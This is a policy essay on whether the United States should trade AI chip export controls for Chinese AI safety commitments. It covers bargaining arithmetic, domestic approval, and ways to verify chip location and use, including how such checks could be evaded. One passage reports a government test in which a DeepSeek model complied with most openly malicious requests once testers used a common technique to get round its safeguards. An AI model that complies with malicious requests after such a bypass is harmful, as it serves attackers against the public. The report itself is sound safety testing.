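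If the controls hardly slow China, the United States gives up little by lifting them, but China also gains little and has no reason to accept serious limits in return. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, agrees with Mallaby that the controls work poorly but does not reach the same conclusion. It cites smuggling and developers such as DeepSeek that have learned to do more with less computing power, and it recommends adding other limits, such as on who can run advanced models and at what scale.

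Beijing probably doesn't badly want relief from the controls for its own sake, since it spent 2026 turning H200s away. Mallaby could reply that it might, as he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and Chinese ministries complain about discrimination as well as lost business. His case would be stronger if he distinguished between the different controls. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that those on high-bandwidth memory still hold Huawei back a great deal, so Beijing might make a substantial concession to have them lifted. The United States would also lose a great deal by lifting them, and Mallaby would have to show that his pact was worth it.

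Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, debated Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said a developer could still make a good model with relatively few chips, but each generation needed more. By 2027 or 2028, he thought, China might lack the computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time. When Mallaby raised the loopholes, McGuire conceded that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. The remote-access rule has since narrowed part of that loophole.

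For a negotiator, the two men differ mainly on timing. If the controls are becoming less effective, Washington should trade them soon, while China will still give something in return. If they are becoming more effective, Washington will be able to get more for them in two years. The evidence is mixed, since Chinese models had nearly caught up on benchmarks by October 2026 but the gap in computing power remained enormous.

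Distillation may explain some of this. A developer distils a rival's model by querying it many times and training its own model on the answers, which saves much computing power and research. Mallaby told The Wire China that McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more if American companies make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models. That would favour waiting, but it is a prediction, and McGuire helped to make the policy he is defending.

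### Would more pressure bring Beijing round?

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing cares more about catching up with the United States than about dangerous models in the hands of terrorists. He therefore expects it to use safety talks to get technology, as he thinks it did in Geneva. He sees three ways to change this: loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure". He favors the last, in which Washington would close every loophole and try to extend its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, while holding safety talks that excluded the controls.

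The pressure is supposed to work through fear. If American AI were far ahead and its lead were growing, Chinese leaders would see it as a threat to their own security and want limits on it, even modest ones. They would keep their side of the agreement because they feared that the US would use its superior models to catch them cheating.

This is a more serious bargaining strategy than refusing to discuss chips, but it has gaps. The United States would have to offer limits on its own AI, and it would have less reason to do so with a two-year lead than it has now. McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement made today, yet his future agreement depends on detecting violations. Better AI models might make that possible, but nobody has shown how to use them to determine what a Chinese laboratory is training.

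The nuclear history McGuire draws on doesn't clearly support him either. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. McGuire dates the first real agreements to 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and credits the crisis with changing how leaders on both sides thought. The United States had far more warheads at the time, so its lead may have helped. But by his account, the main cause of the agreements was fear of a shared catastrophe, which tighter chip controls wouldn't produce.

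Washington has been applying pressure since October 2022. Beijing has kept talking through several rounds of new controls and has promised very little. McGuire can fairly say that the controls leaked too much to test his theory, but that also means the theory has little evidence behind it so far.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, expects pressure on China to harm safety talks. In a Substack post quoted by Domino Theory, he responded to a paper in which Anthropic called for both tighter controls and safety talks. He objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper cooperation on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He also thought that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". This is plausible at the level of individual experts. A Chinese engineer takes a risk by admitting to a weakness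 in a model, and the risk is greater if the Americans in the talks want to cripple the company that made it.

The Chinese reaction to Anthropic's paper gives him some support. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that the company had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. But an angry article in an official newspaper is not a refusal to talk, and the New York session went ahead in September.

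Triolo claimed only that denying China chips makes technical dialogue harder, and the thin results of 2026 neither confirm nor refute that. The two governments held no talks on AI risk before the controls began, so there is no earlier period to compare. His argument also doesn't commit him to a trade. Washington could follow his advice by holding off on new controls and choosing its words more carefully.

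Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out a more specific drawback of the controls in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI). Engineers may one day be able to build checks into AI chips that let governments verify how developers use them. If the controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, Washington would learn much less from checks built into Nvidia's. Ding accepts that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but he thinks their supporters should acknowledge it.

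### What has the United States done with its lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) was published on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. It argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If the United States closed the loopholes in its controls and stopped distillation, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had such a lead.

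Its evidence on Chinese safety practice is fairly strong. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. A US government testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Thorbecke cites a later count by the research group Concordia AI, in which 5 of 10 leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release over the past year. The samples differ, so the two counts do not establish a trend, but both show that many leading developers were not reporting safety results.

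Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they fell behind, which is a reason to check its argument. Its own estimates make this partly possible. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), the company said that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. By that estimate, the American lead before R1 was about as long as the one Anthropic now recommends.

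Some of that time went into safety. Leading American companies wrote their first policies on testing for extreme risks, and in October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. But the companies kept releasing models quickly, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Thorbecke observes that American executives often blame China for the race, although the years since ChatGPT suggest they feel the most pressure from one another.

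A national lead doesn't directly relieve that pressure. Suppose OpenAI is one month ahead of Google and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If tighter controls extend its lead over the Chinese developer to 18 months, OpenAI is still only one month ahead of Google and would lose that lead if it delayed two months for testing. The longer national lead helps only if all the American companies slow down together, because the government requires it or because they agree to.

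McGuire seems to have something like this in mind. According to Domino Theory, he told Politico that a lead would let the United States develop the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Washington has taken some steps, including an executive order, mentioned by MacCarthy and Schonander, that sets up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. But Trump's reluctance about guardrails makes it doubtful that his administration would use a longer lead to slow American developers.

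AI companies have begun to ask for a common slowdown. In June 2026 Anthropic said that slower development "would likely be a good thing", and in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns until developers had agreed on shared standards. Researchers at Fudan University note that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its appeal. Whatever its motives, Anthropic addressed the appeal to the world's major laboratories, which suggests that an American lead alone had not given it enough room to slow down.

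Claude Mythos is the best evidence on the other side. In April Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, so they could repair their software before the public had a similar model. Firefox's developers used it to help fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology.

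The public release came only nine weeks after the original announcement, but defenders have longer than that to prepare. They have until someone less careful builds an equivalent model, and a larger lead over China would probably extend that time. If a Chinese developer had published a similar open-weight model in April, defenders would have had no head start. A lead can therefore improve safety when a company chooses to hold a model back. This is a good reason not to give up computing power for little in return, but it doesn't rule out a trade, because a Chinese commitment to hold back such models would protect the same defenders if Beijing kept it.

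The value of a one- or two-year lead also depends on how fast countries put AI to use. Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armies. If AI does the same, a lead of months is worth less, and the controls' long-term effect of pushing China to build its own chip industry matters more. Anthropic, however, expects armies to deploy new capabilities within weeks. Mythos suggests that Anthropic is right about hacking, where a new model can start finding weaknesses in software almost at once. Ding's evidence is more persuasive for slower changes, such as reorganising an army's logistics.

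### Would China act without payment?

Other analysts want to talk to China about safety without offering or threatening anything. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, convenes unofficial meetings of American and Chinese experts. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he rejects any deal that exchanges chips for safety but thinks serious talks have become possible since Geneva. He gives the example of Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said resembled his company's.

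Singer wants the governments to discuss how to test models, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. But he thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He doesn't say much about why the trade is a bad idea, but his account of Chinese progress suggests a reason. If Chinese laboratories already test for extreme risks because they consider them real, Washington would be giving up chip controls in return for something the laboratories would do anyway.

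His colleague Matt Sheehan makes the fullest argument against bargaining in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that making AI safe is a research problem that keeps changing, so people have to want to solve it, and a government that treats safety as a concession to a foreign power will work on it half-heartedly. He writes that "we should walk away" if Chinese officials are interested only in chips.

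Under Sheehan's alternative, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country acts because it believes that safety serves its own interests, and the two exchange methods and warnings along the way. He would even share a technique that made an adversary's model, say, 2% more capable if it also made the model 25% safer. He doesn't expect the talks to create trust. An American official can't verify a Chinese claim to take some risk seriously, but a few hours of detailed questions will often reveal whether anyone has thought about it. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action but apply it more strictly. They object to McGuire's goal of mutual limits on AI development and to Triolo's suggestion that the governments define red lines for cyber operations and biosecurity, which they think is too ambitious for an early round.

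Sheehan's point about half-hearted compliance is right for some commitments but not others. A laboratory can test its models half-heartedly, and outsiders may never know. But anyone can see whether a developer has published a model's weights, so if it promises to keep them private, how willingly it complies doesn't matter much.

Self-interest also has limits as a reason for China to restrict dangerous models. China has its own reasons to stop hackers from attacking Chinese banks, and Mallaby thinks Beijing would quite likely restrict a model like Mythos at home. But he worries that it might still let companies export open-weight versions, because the damage would fall mostly on Western networks. Holding such a model back would be a sacrifice for China, and much of the benefit would go to other countries. Offering chips in return for this kind of commitment could therefore change what China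 does.

If Washington trades chips for a Chinese commitment to stop publishing model weights, it might get something that was about to happen anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby he was not sure how much longer it could keep publishing its models' weights, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have started keeping their best models private. MacCarthy and Schonander also argue that, because the American government has itself encouraged open models since 2025, the request would look like an attempt to weaken Chinese competitors. Washington would probably have to restrict American open-weight models as part of the deal.

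Trading chips for safety commitments might also teach Beijing to withhold cooperation it would otherwise have given, and the 2023 fentanyl case is a warning. Thorbecke wants the safety talks kept separate from tariffs and chips because the risks cross borders regardless of what the two governments trade.

Governments sometimes pay a rival to do something that is in the rival's own interest. From the early 1990s the United States spent heavily on securing and dismantling former Soviet nuclear weapons, even though Russia had strong reason to keep them away from terrorists. But Russia could not afford the work, and the money went directly into locks, guards and dismantling. China has the money to test its models, and chips would not in themselves improve safety. They would also let Chinese developers build more powerful models sooner.

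### A worked example

Some invented numbers can show how these considerations fit together. Suppose American officials value a Chinese commitment at 100 points if China keeps it, and think that easing a control would cost the United States 60 points whether China keeps it or not. The trade pays only if

chance of compliance × value of the commitment > cost of easing.

The trade breaks even at a 60% chance that China complies. At 50%, the commitment is worth 50 points on average, so the United States loses 10 by trading. At 80%, it is worth 80 points on average, so the United States gains 20.

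This calculation assumes that China would do nothing without payment. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance it would take the same step for its own reasons. The payment then buys only the increase in that chance:

(chance with the trade − chance without it) × value of the commitment > cost of easing.

| Chance of compliance with the trade | Net gain if China would otherwise do nothing | Net gain if there is a 30% chance it would act anyway |
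|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −40 |
| 80% | +20 | −10 |

A trade that looked good at 80% now loses 10 points. Singer and Sheehan's optimism about Chinese self-interest is therefore a reason against trading chips for a safety commitment, even if China would keep its promise.

The two sides of the debate can be read as disagreeing about these quantities. Mallaby thinks the US would lose little by easing controls and gain a great deal from a pact. McGuire thinks the US would lose a lot and that China is unlikely to comply. Settling the disagreement would take evidence about these quantities, which the arithmetic can't supply. Reducing the loss from easing helps the case for a trade as much as raising the odds of compliance. For instance, if Washington could ease a control at a loss of 20 points, the trade would be worthwhile at an 80% chance of compliance even in the less favourable column.

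The US could reduce what it gives up only so far, because China's gain would probably shrink too. If the Chinese government thought the commitment would set it back 30 points, it would refuse any relaxation worth less than that to it. A trade is easiest to find where China values relief from a control more than Washington values keeping it.

### Approval at home

The example so far treats each country as a single bargainer. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign counterparts and with their own legislators, officials and interest groups. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can conclude a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Approval need not involve a formal vote. For example, a president who could ease a control alone would still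 have to consider whether Congress would respond by passing a ban.

In the better case from the example, China has an 80% chance of complying and no chance of acting without a deal, and the trade gains 20 points. Suppose proposing the deal would use up 6 points' worth of the president's goodwill and time, and neither side would have to do anything before Congress decided. If the chance that Congress would let the deal stand were only 25%, the attempt would be worth 0.25 × 20 − 6 = −1. A president could reasonably decide not to propose the deal, even though the trade itself would benefit the country. The chance of approval would have to exceed 30% for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the chance of compliance were 50%, the trade would lose points even with approval, so no amount of support in Congress would make it worth proposing.

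Beijing has to make a similar estimate of whether Washington will keep its side of the deal. If China values the relaxation at 50 points and the burden of its own commitment at 30, it needs at least a 60% chance that the relaxation will last, assuming that an early reversal would leave it with no benefit. Opposition in Congress lowers that chance. It may also make Chinese officials less careful about keeping their commitment, because they expect to lose what they received for it, and that would reduce the American gain.

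Putnam noticed that a negotiator can benefit from a small win-set, the range of deals his legislature would accept. If he can truthfully say that it would accept nothing more, he may get better terms. Bessent could tell He Lifeng that Congress will never allow Blackwell sales, and ask him to settle for a smaller concession. But the United States would be offering chips in exchange for safety commitments, so He Lifeng could offer a smaller commitment in return, and the Americans might not find it worth having.

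Putnam pointed out that linking two issues can also bring in new supporters at home. Chip companies that want sales and legislators who want limits on AI could in principle both back an exchange, but neither Nvidia nor Warren has called for one. An administration would therefore have to build that coalition almost from scratch, while McGuire's policy already has the support of large majorities.

The parallel approach needs much less approval. US officials can compare testing methods with their Chinese counterparts without a vote in Congress or a change to any chip rule, and they can stop if they learn nothing. But they can't offer China chips in exchange for something it would otherwise refuse to do. If Mallaby is right that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and let companies publish it abroad, exchanging testing methods would not solve that problem.

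## What would a workable exchange contain?

An exchange of chips for safety commitments could fail even if both governments wanted it. American companies can deliver chips within months, but China would have to keep a promise about dangerous AI models for years. If China broke the promise, the United States would have to notice and still have something to withhold. Negotiators would therefore have to ask how easily the United States could reverse each concession and how soon it could detect a breach of each commitment.

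### What Washington could take back

The table ranks six possible concessions from the cheapest and most reversible to the costliest and least reversible.

| US concession | How Washington could end it | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls for a fixed period | Issue a new rule | Anything its companies bought during the freeze |
| Rented computing power abroad | Make the provider cut off the customer | Models it had already trained |
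| A yearly quota of chips such as the H200 | Refuse the next licences | Every chip delivered |
| Newer chips such as the B200 | Refuse the next licences | Every chip delivered, each with more than twice an H200's computing power |
| High-bandwidth memory | Refuse the next licences | Chips built with the memory, and any stockpile |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | Refuse further tools, parts and servicing | Machines that can produce chips for years |

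BIS can withdraw a promise in a day because the promise is only a policy. But a licence controls only the sale, so once a chip is installed in China, US officials can't remove it or switch it off remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use, and puts enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature.

Washington can't recall chipmaking tools either, but the tools need servicing, which gives the United States and its allies some lasting control over them. Once Huawei has built memory chips into a processor, they are as hard to recover as any other chip.

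A freeze on new controls would also carry a risk for the United States. Chinese companies could use the freeze to buy equipment that the rules don't yet cover, such as the machines Huawei needs to stack circuits, and they would keep it after the freeze ended. Washington could reduce that risk by exempting a few named technologies. The ranking holds only for similar quantities, since allowing China to buy a thousand B200s would be a much smaller concession than allowing it to buy a million H200s. Negotiators could compare such offers by the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP).

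Renting is nearly as easy to reverse as a promise because the hardware stays in someone else's building, but access has to be cut off before the training run ends. If American officials needed two months to establish a breach, a company renting 100,000 H200s would have finished the hypothetical run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations well before then. A company renting 10,000 would be about a third of the way through. A relaxed remote-access rule could therefore allow more than the present 760 or so H200s and still cap each customer at, say, 10,000 (about 158 million TPP).

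### Which promises outsiders could check

A limit on publishing the weights of dangerous models is the easiest commitment to check, because anyone can see what a company has published. Agreeing on which models it covers is harder. The two governments would need common tests with a pass mark, for instance on how many unknown software flaws a model can find. A developer might still evade the limit by publishing through a foreign affiliate or claiming that someone had leaked the weights. A breach would be permanent, since users keep their copies.

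American officials could partly verify incident alerts. They could test the channel by sending a message and timing the reply, and they would learn of some unreported incidents from victims or their own intelligence. They could not tell how many other incidents China had left out.

Testing before release is harder to check, but China's regulators already run a mandatory registration and testing system, as Sheehan notes, and could add tests for skill in hacking or biology. If a company then published its model openly, American specialists could repeat the tests and compare their results with the company's. That would expose careless testing, but only after the release. If the company kept the model private, the specialists would depend on what it let them see. The Economist describes a compromise in which both countries use common tests and keep the results to themselves. This would protect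 technical secrets, but neither side could check the other's results.

Limits on training runs would be the hardest to check. A run takes place indoors and need not produce anything public. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer could split a large run among several small data centres, and a government that controlled the sites could disguise training as ordinary use. As algorithms improve, smaller runs also become worth monitoring. An agreement would have to cover chips that the United States never licensed, including Huawei's and the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have brought into China.

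### Following a licensed chip

Checking American chips in China would start with a register. The exporter would record each chip's serial number, its buyer and the data centre where the buyer planned to install it. Each advanced chip also contains a unique cryptographic key that can confirm its identity.

A location check uses that key. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

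greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km.

If a chip replies to a server's message after three milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres from that server. Measurements from several servers each give a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented chips, so that customers need not trust the provider's word about where the chips are. One of the 169 reference points that responded in its trial gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered the wrong location, so the servers' own locations need checking too.

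This method is close to practical use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a survey of ten ways to check exported chips, rates its effectiveness as high and puts the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tried a simple version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. In November 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America) reported that Nvidia's representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this". The chip industry's trade association had called such mandates "potentially infeasible" in March.

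There are several ways to evade a ping-based location check. An owner can slow the replies down, which widens the area where the chip could be until the result is useless. A fast private line can make a distant chip look near if the distance is calculated from ordinary internet speeds. Someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's key could answer for it from elsewhere. The method also fails while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. Even when it works, a ping only reports a problem. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip that could enforce location limits itself, points out that someone else then has to act on the report.

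A chips-for-safety deal would need more precise location checks than anti-smuggling schemes usually do. Those schemes aim to show that a chip is not in China. Under a deal, the chips would be there legally, and Washington would want to know that they were still in Alibaba's data centre and not in a military laboratory in the same city. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes location checks as usually precise to the country level, and much more precise if the trusted server is very close. Beijing would therefore have to accept American-trusted servers in or near Chinese data centres, although some Chinese officials already fear that American chips contain tracking functions.

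The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would make some form of checking compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require it. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let the department choose among periodic audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, location pings and other methods. Certification would not work for chips that a Chinese company runs, which leaves mainly audits and pings. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, makes the fair objection that "periodic" audits could give owners time to move the evidence.

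### Reports and inspections

Data centres already collect much of the data a monitor would want. Cloud providers record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari rates this source as usable now. Researchers have also built software that recognised AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to evade detection, and its accuracy falls when they spread a training run over several providers.

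Power use gives a cruder check. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 750,000 of them would need about 525 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. A load that large is hard to hide, but it shows only that a large computing site exists, not whether the site is training a model or simulating the climate.

Inspectors could check the reports on site by comparing serial numbers with the register. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but invasive and expensive. Copied labels could defeat this check. In an American criminal case from 2026, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro put copied labels on dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against copied labels by switching on a chip and using its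 key to verify its identity.

A cheaper method is to choose serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer had diverted 1% of 750,000 chips, or 7,500, the chance that 300 random requests would miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sending in 300 chips would also cause little disruption. One American computing centre with 1,056 advanced chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults, and at that rate the owners of 750,000 chips would already be replacing more than 3,000 a year. The United States would still need storage and trained staff at its consulates, and China would have to allow the requests.

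All these checks start from declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visits to known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. To find hidden data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests infrared satellite images, records from companies that supply specialised parts, protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspect sites. American intelligence agencies can do some of this without China's permission. Inspecting a suspect site would require a much more intrusive agreement than any the two governments have publicly discussed.

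### Chips that record their own use

A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Slowing the connections between chips could limit training, which requires large numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a finished model can answer users with far fewer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow its inspectorate to impose such limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers them promising and probably possible with existing technology, but warns that developers are learning to train across slow connections. Even data centres with a few hundred chips might eventually need monitoring.

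A more direct approach would have the chip count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari thinks they would be weak protection against an owner who wanted to cheat. A stronger design puts a separate processor inside a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Another spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops work when a licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1% of an H100.

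Nobody has built a working version of either. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. Counting from 2026, limits on training that rely on such hardware could begin in roughly 2032 to 2034 at best. The H200s that the US might sell China now would not have this hardware. Ansari's standard for success is a seal that shows tampering, as with nuclear safeguards, rather than a chip that nobody can break into. But if China removed the seals from a large stock of chips, Washington would know about the breach and be unable to recover the chips.

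An exchange in the next year or two would therefore have to rest on commitments that need little special hardware, such as limits on publishing weights. Inspectors and location pings could check compliance with American conditions on where chips are located, but they could do little to enforce a limit on training.

### Releasing 750,000 chips in stages

Washington could reduce the damage from a broken promise by delivering its concession gradually. H200 sales are one example of a concession it could phase in, although Beijing has been turning the chips away. Washington has cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in total. At 15,824 TPP per chip, that is about 12 billion TPP, roughly a thousand times the limit BIS has set for renting to Chinese-owned customers.

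Suppose China promises not to publish the weights of dangerous models for three years and receives chips in return. The table compares five timetables for this exchange, assuming that each side immediately notices a breach and stops carrying out its part of the deal.

| Timetable | Most the US could deliver without getting compliance in return | Longest China could comply without getting chips in return |
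|---|---|---|
| All 750,000 at the start | 750,000 chips (12 billion TPP) | No time |
| All 750,000 after three years | None | Three years |
| 250,000 at the start of each year | 250,000 chips (4 billion TPP) | No time |
| 250,000 at the end of each year | None | One year |
| 62,500 at the start of each quarter | 62,500 chips (1 billion TPP) | No time |

If China broke its promise just after the first yearly delivery, it would keep 250,000 chips but lose the chance to get 500,000 more. If it broke the promise in the third year, it would keep all 750,000, but the United States would have had two years of compliance in return for the first 500,000. If the United States stopped deliveries first, China would be free to publish models again, but its companies might be left with half-empty buildings and could not recover the time they had spent withholding models.

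Smaller stages help only if monitoring is quick. If a breach went unnoticed for a year, Washington would send four quarterly deliveries, totaling the same 250,000 chips as under the yearly timetable. A slow decision has the same effect, and Washington took eight years to decide on the M-11 missiles. The two governments could avoid a similar delay by requiring fresh confirmation from both before each delivery, so that the arrangement would lapse unless they acted. The trade truce already works in much this way.

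After the last delivery, China would have no more chips to lose under the deal, so both sides would need to be discussing a renewal before then. A fixed quota also loses value as the industry grows. Increasing deliveries 2.5 times a year, in line with recent chip sales, would preserve China's incentive to comply. Deliveries would rise from 4 billion TPP to 10 billion and then 25 billion, but the United States could then lose twice the original total in the third year alone.

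Staging deliveries also offers little protection against a single serious breach. Chinese companies could easily keep the promise and collect chips until they built a dangerous model, then publish it. The damage could exceed the value of any chips Washington then withheld. Staged delivery works better for commitments whose benefits build up steadily, such as regular testing, than for those that a single breach could defeat.

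Rented computing power would avoid some of these problems. Washington could loosen the remote-access rule for providers that accept audits and tighten it again within days, and auditors could see from the providers' records how much each Chinese customer was using. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as new and moderately effective. The main gap is that a customer could rent 10,000 chips from each of ten providers, so the providers would have to report to a shared register. Loosening the rule in return for limits on publishing dangerous models would probably be the safest exchange to try first.

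### Earlier plans for conditional access

American rules already contain some of the mechanisms such a deal would need. Under the January 2026 H200 rule, BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what exporters certify. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule went further and gave many countries, though not China, quotas measured in total processing performance (TPP). Under BIS guidance, a company with its own approval would get a separate quota that no longer counted against its host country's.

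BIS also has a Validated End-User programme, initially for China, under which approved foreign companies can receive certain goods without a licence for every shipment. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, treats it as a precedent for making chip exports depend on safety, but is mainly concerned with access for poorer countries. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres, which must keep inventories and report twice a year. BIS presented the change as a way to build "trusted ecosystems" while "foreign adversaries" sought the same chips, so it did not have Chinese data centres in mind.

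The best-known plan for exchanging access to chips for safety rules is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of AI with other members, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. A central body would set standards, each country would write them into its own law, and inspectors and other members would review how well it had done so. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips.

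O'Keefe warned that a badly designed scheme might let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. It would be easy to withdraw some of the benefits he lists, such as subsidised access to finished models or reserved computing capacity for running them, but hard to withdraw others, such as help with building a country's own AI industry.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a stricter version. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies might carry out the largest training runs together. China would start outside that group but could get looser controls if others can verify its assurances. Of these proposals, this comes closest to trading chips for safety with China, but it would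 require far more from Beijing than a limit on publishing weights.

Other plans would restrict everyone, including American developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes worldwide limits on who can buy AI chips and how many, and suspending export privileges for violations. The draft treaty on superintelligence proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop large-scale training. Both plans would need China's participation, but neither is designed as a concession to China.

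Chips for Peace left open whether China would join. O'Keefe expected the United States and its democratic allies to form the core of the group, since they control the supply of advanced chips, and thought the group might have to admit China if China built a successful chip industry of its own. But by then, an offer of American chips would do much less to persuade China to join.
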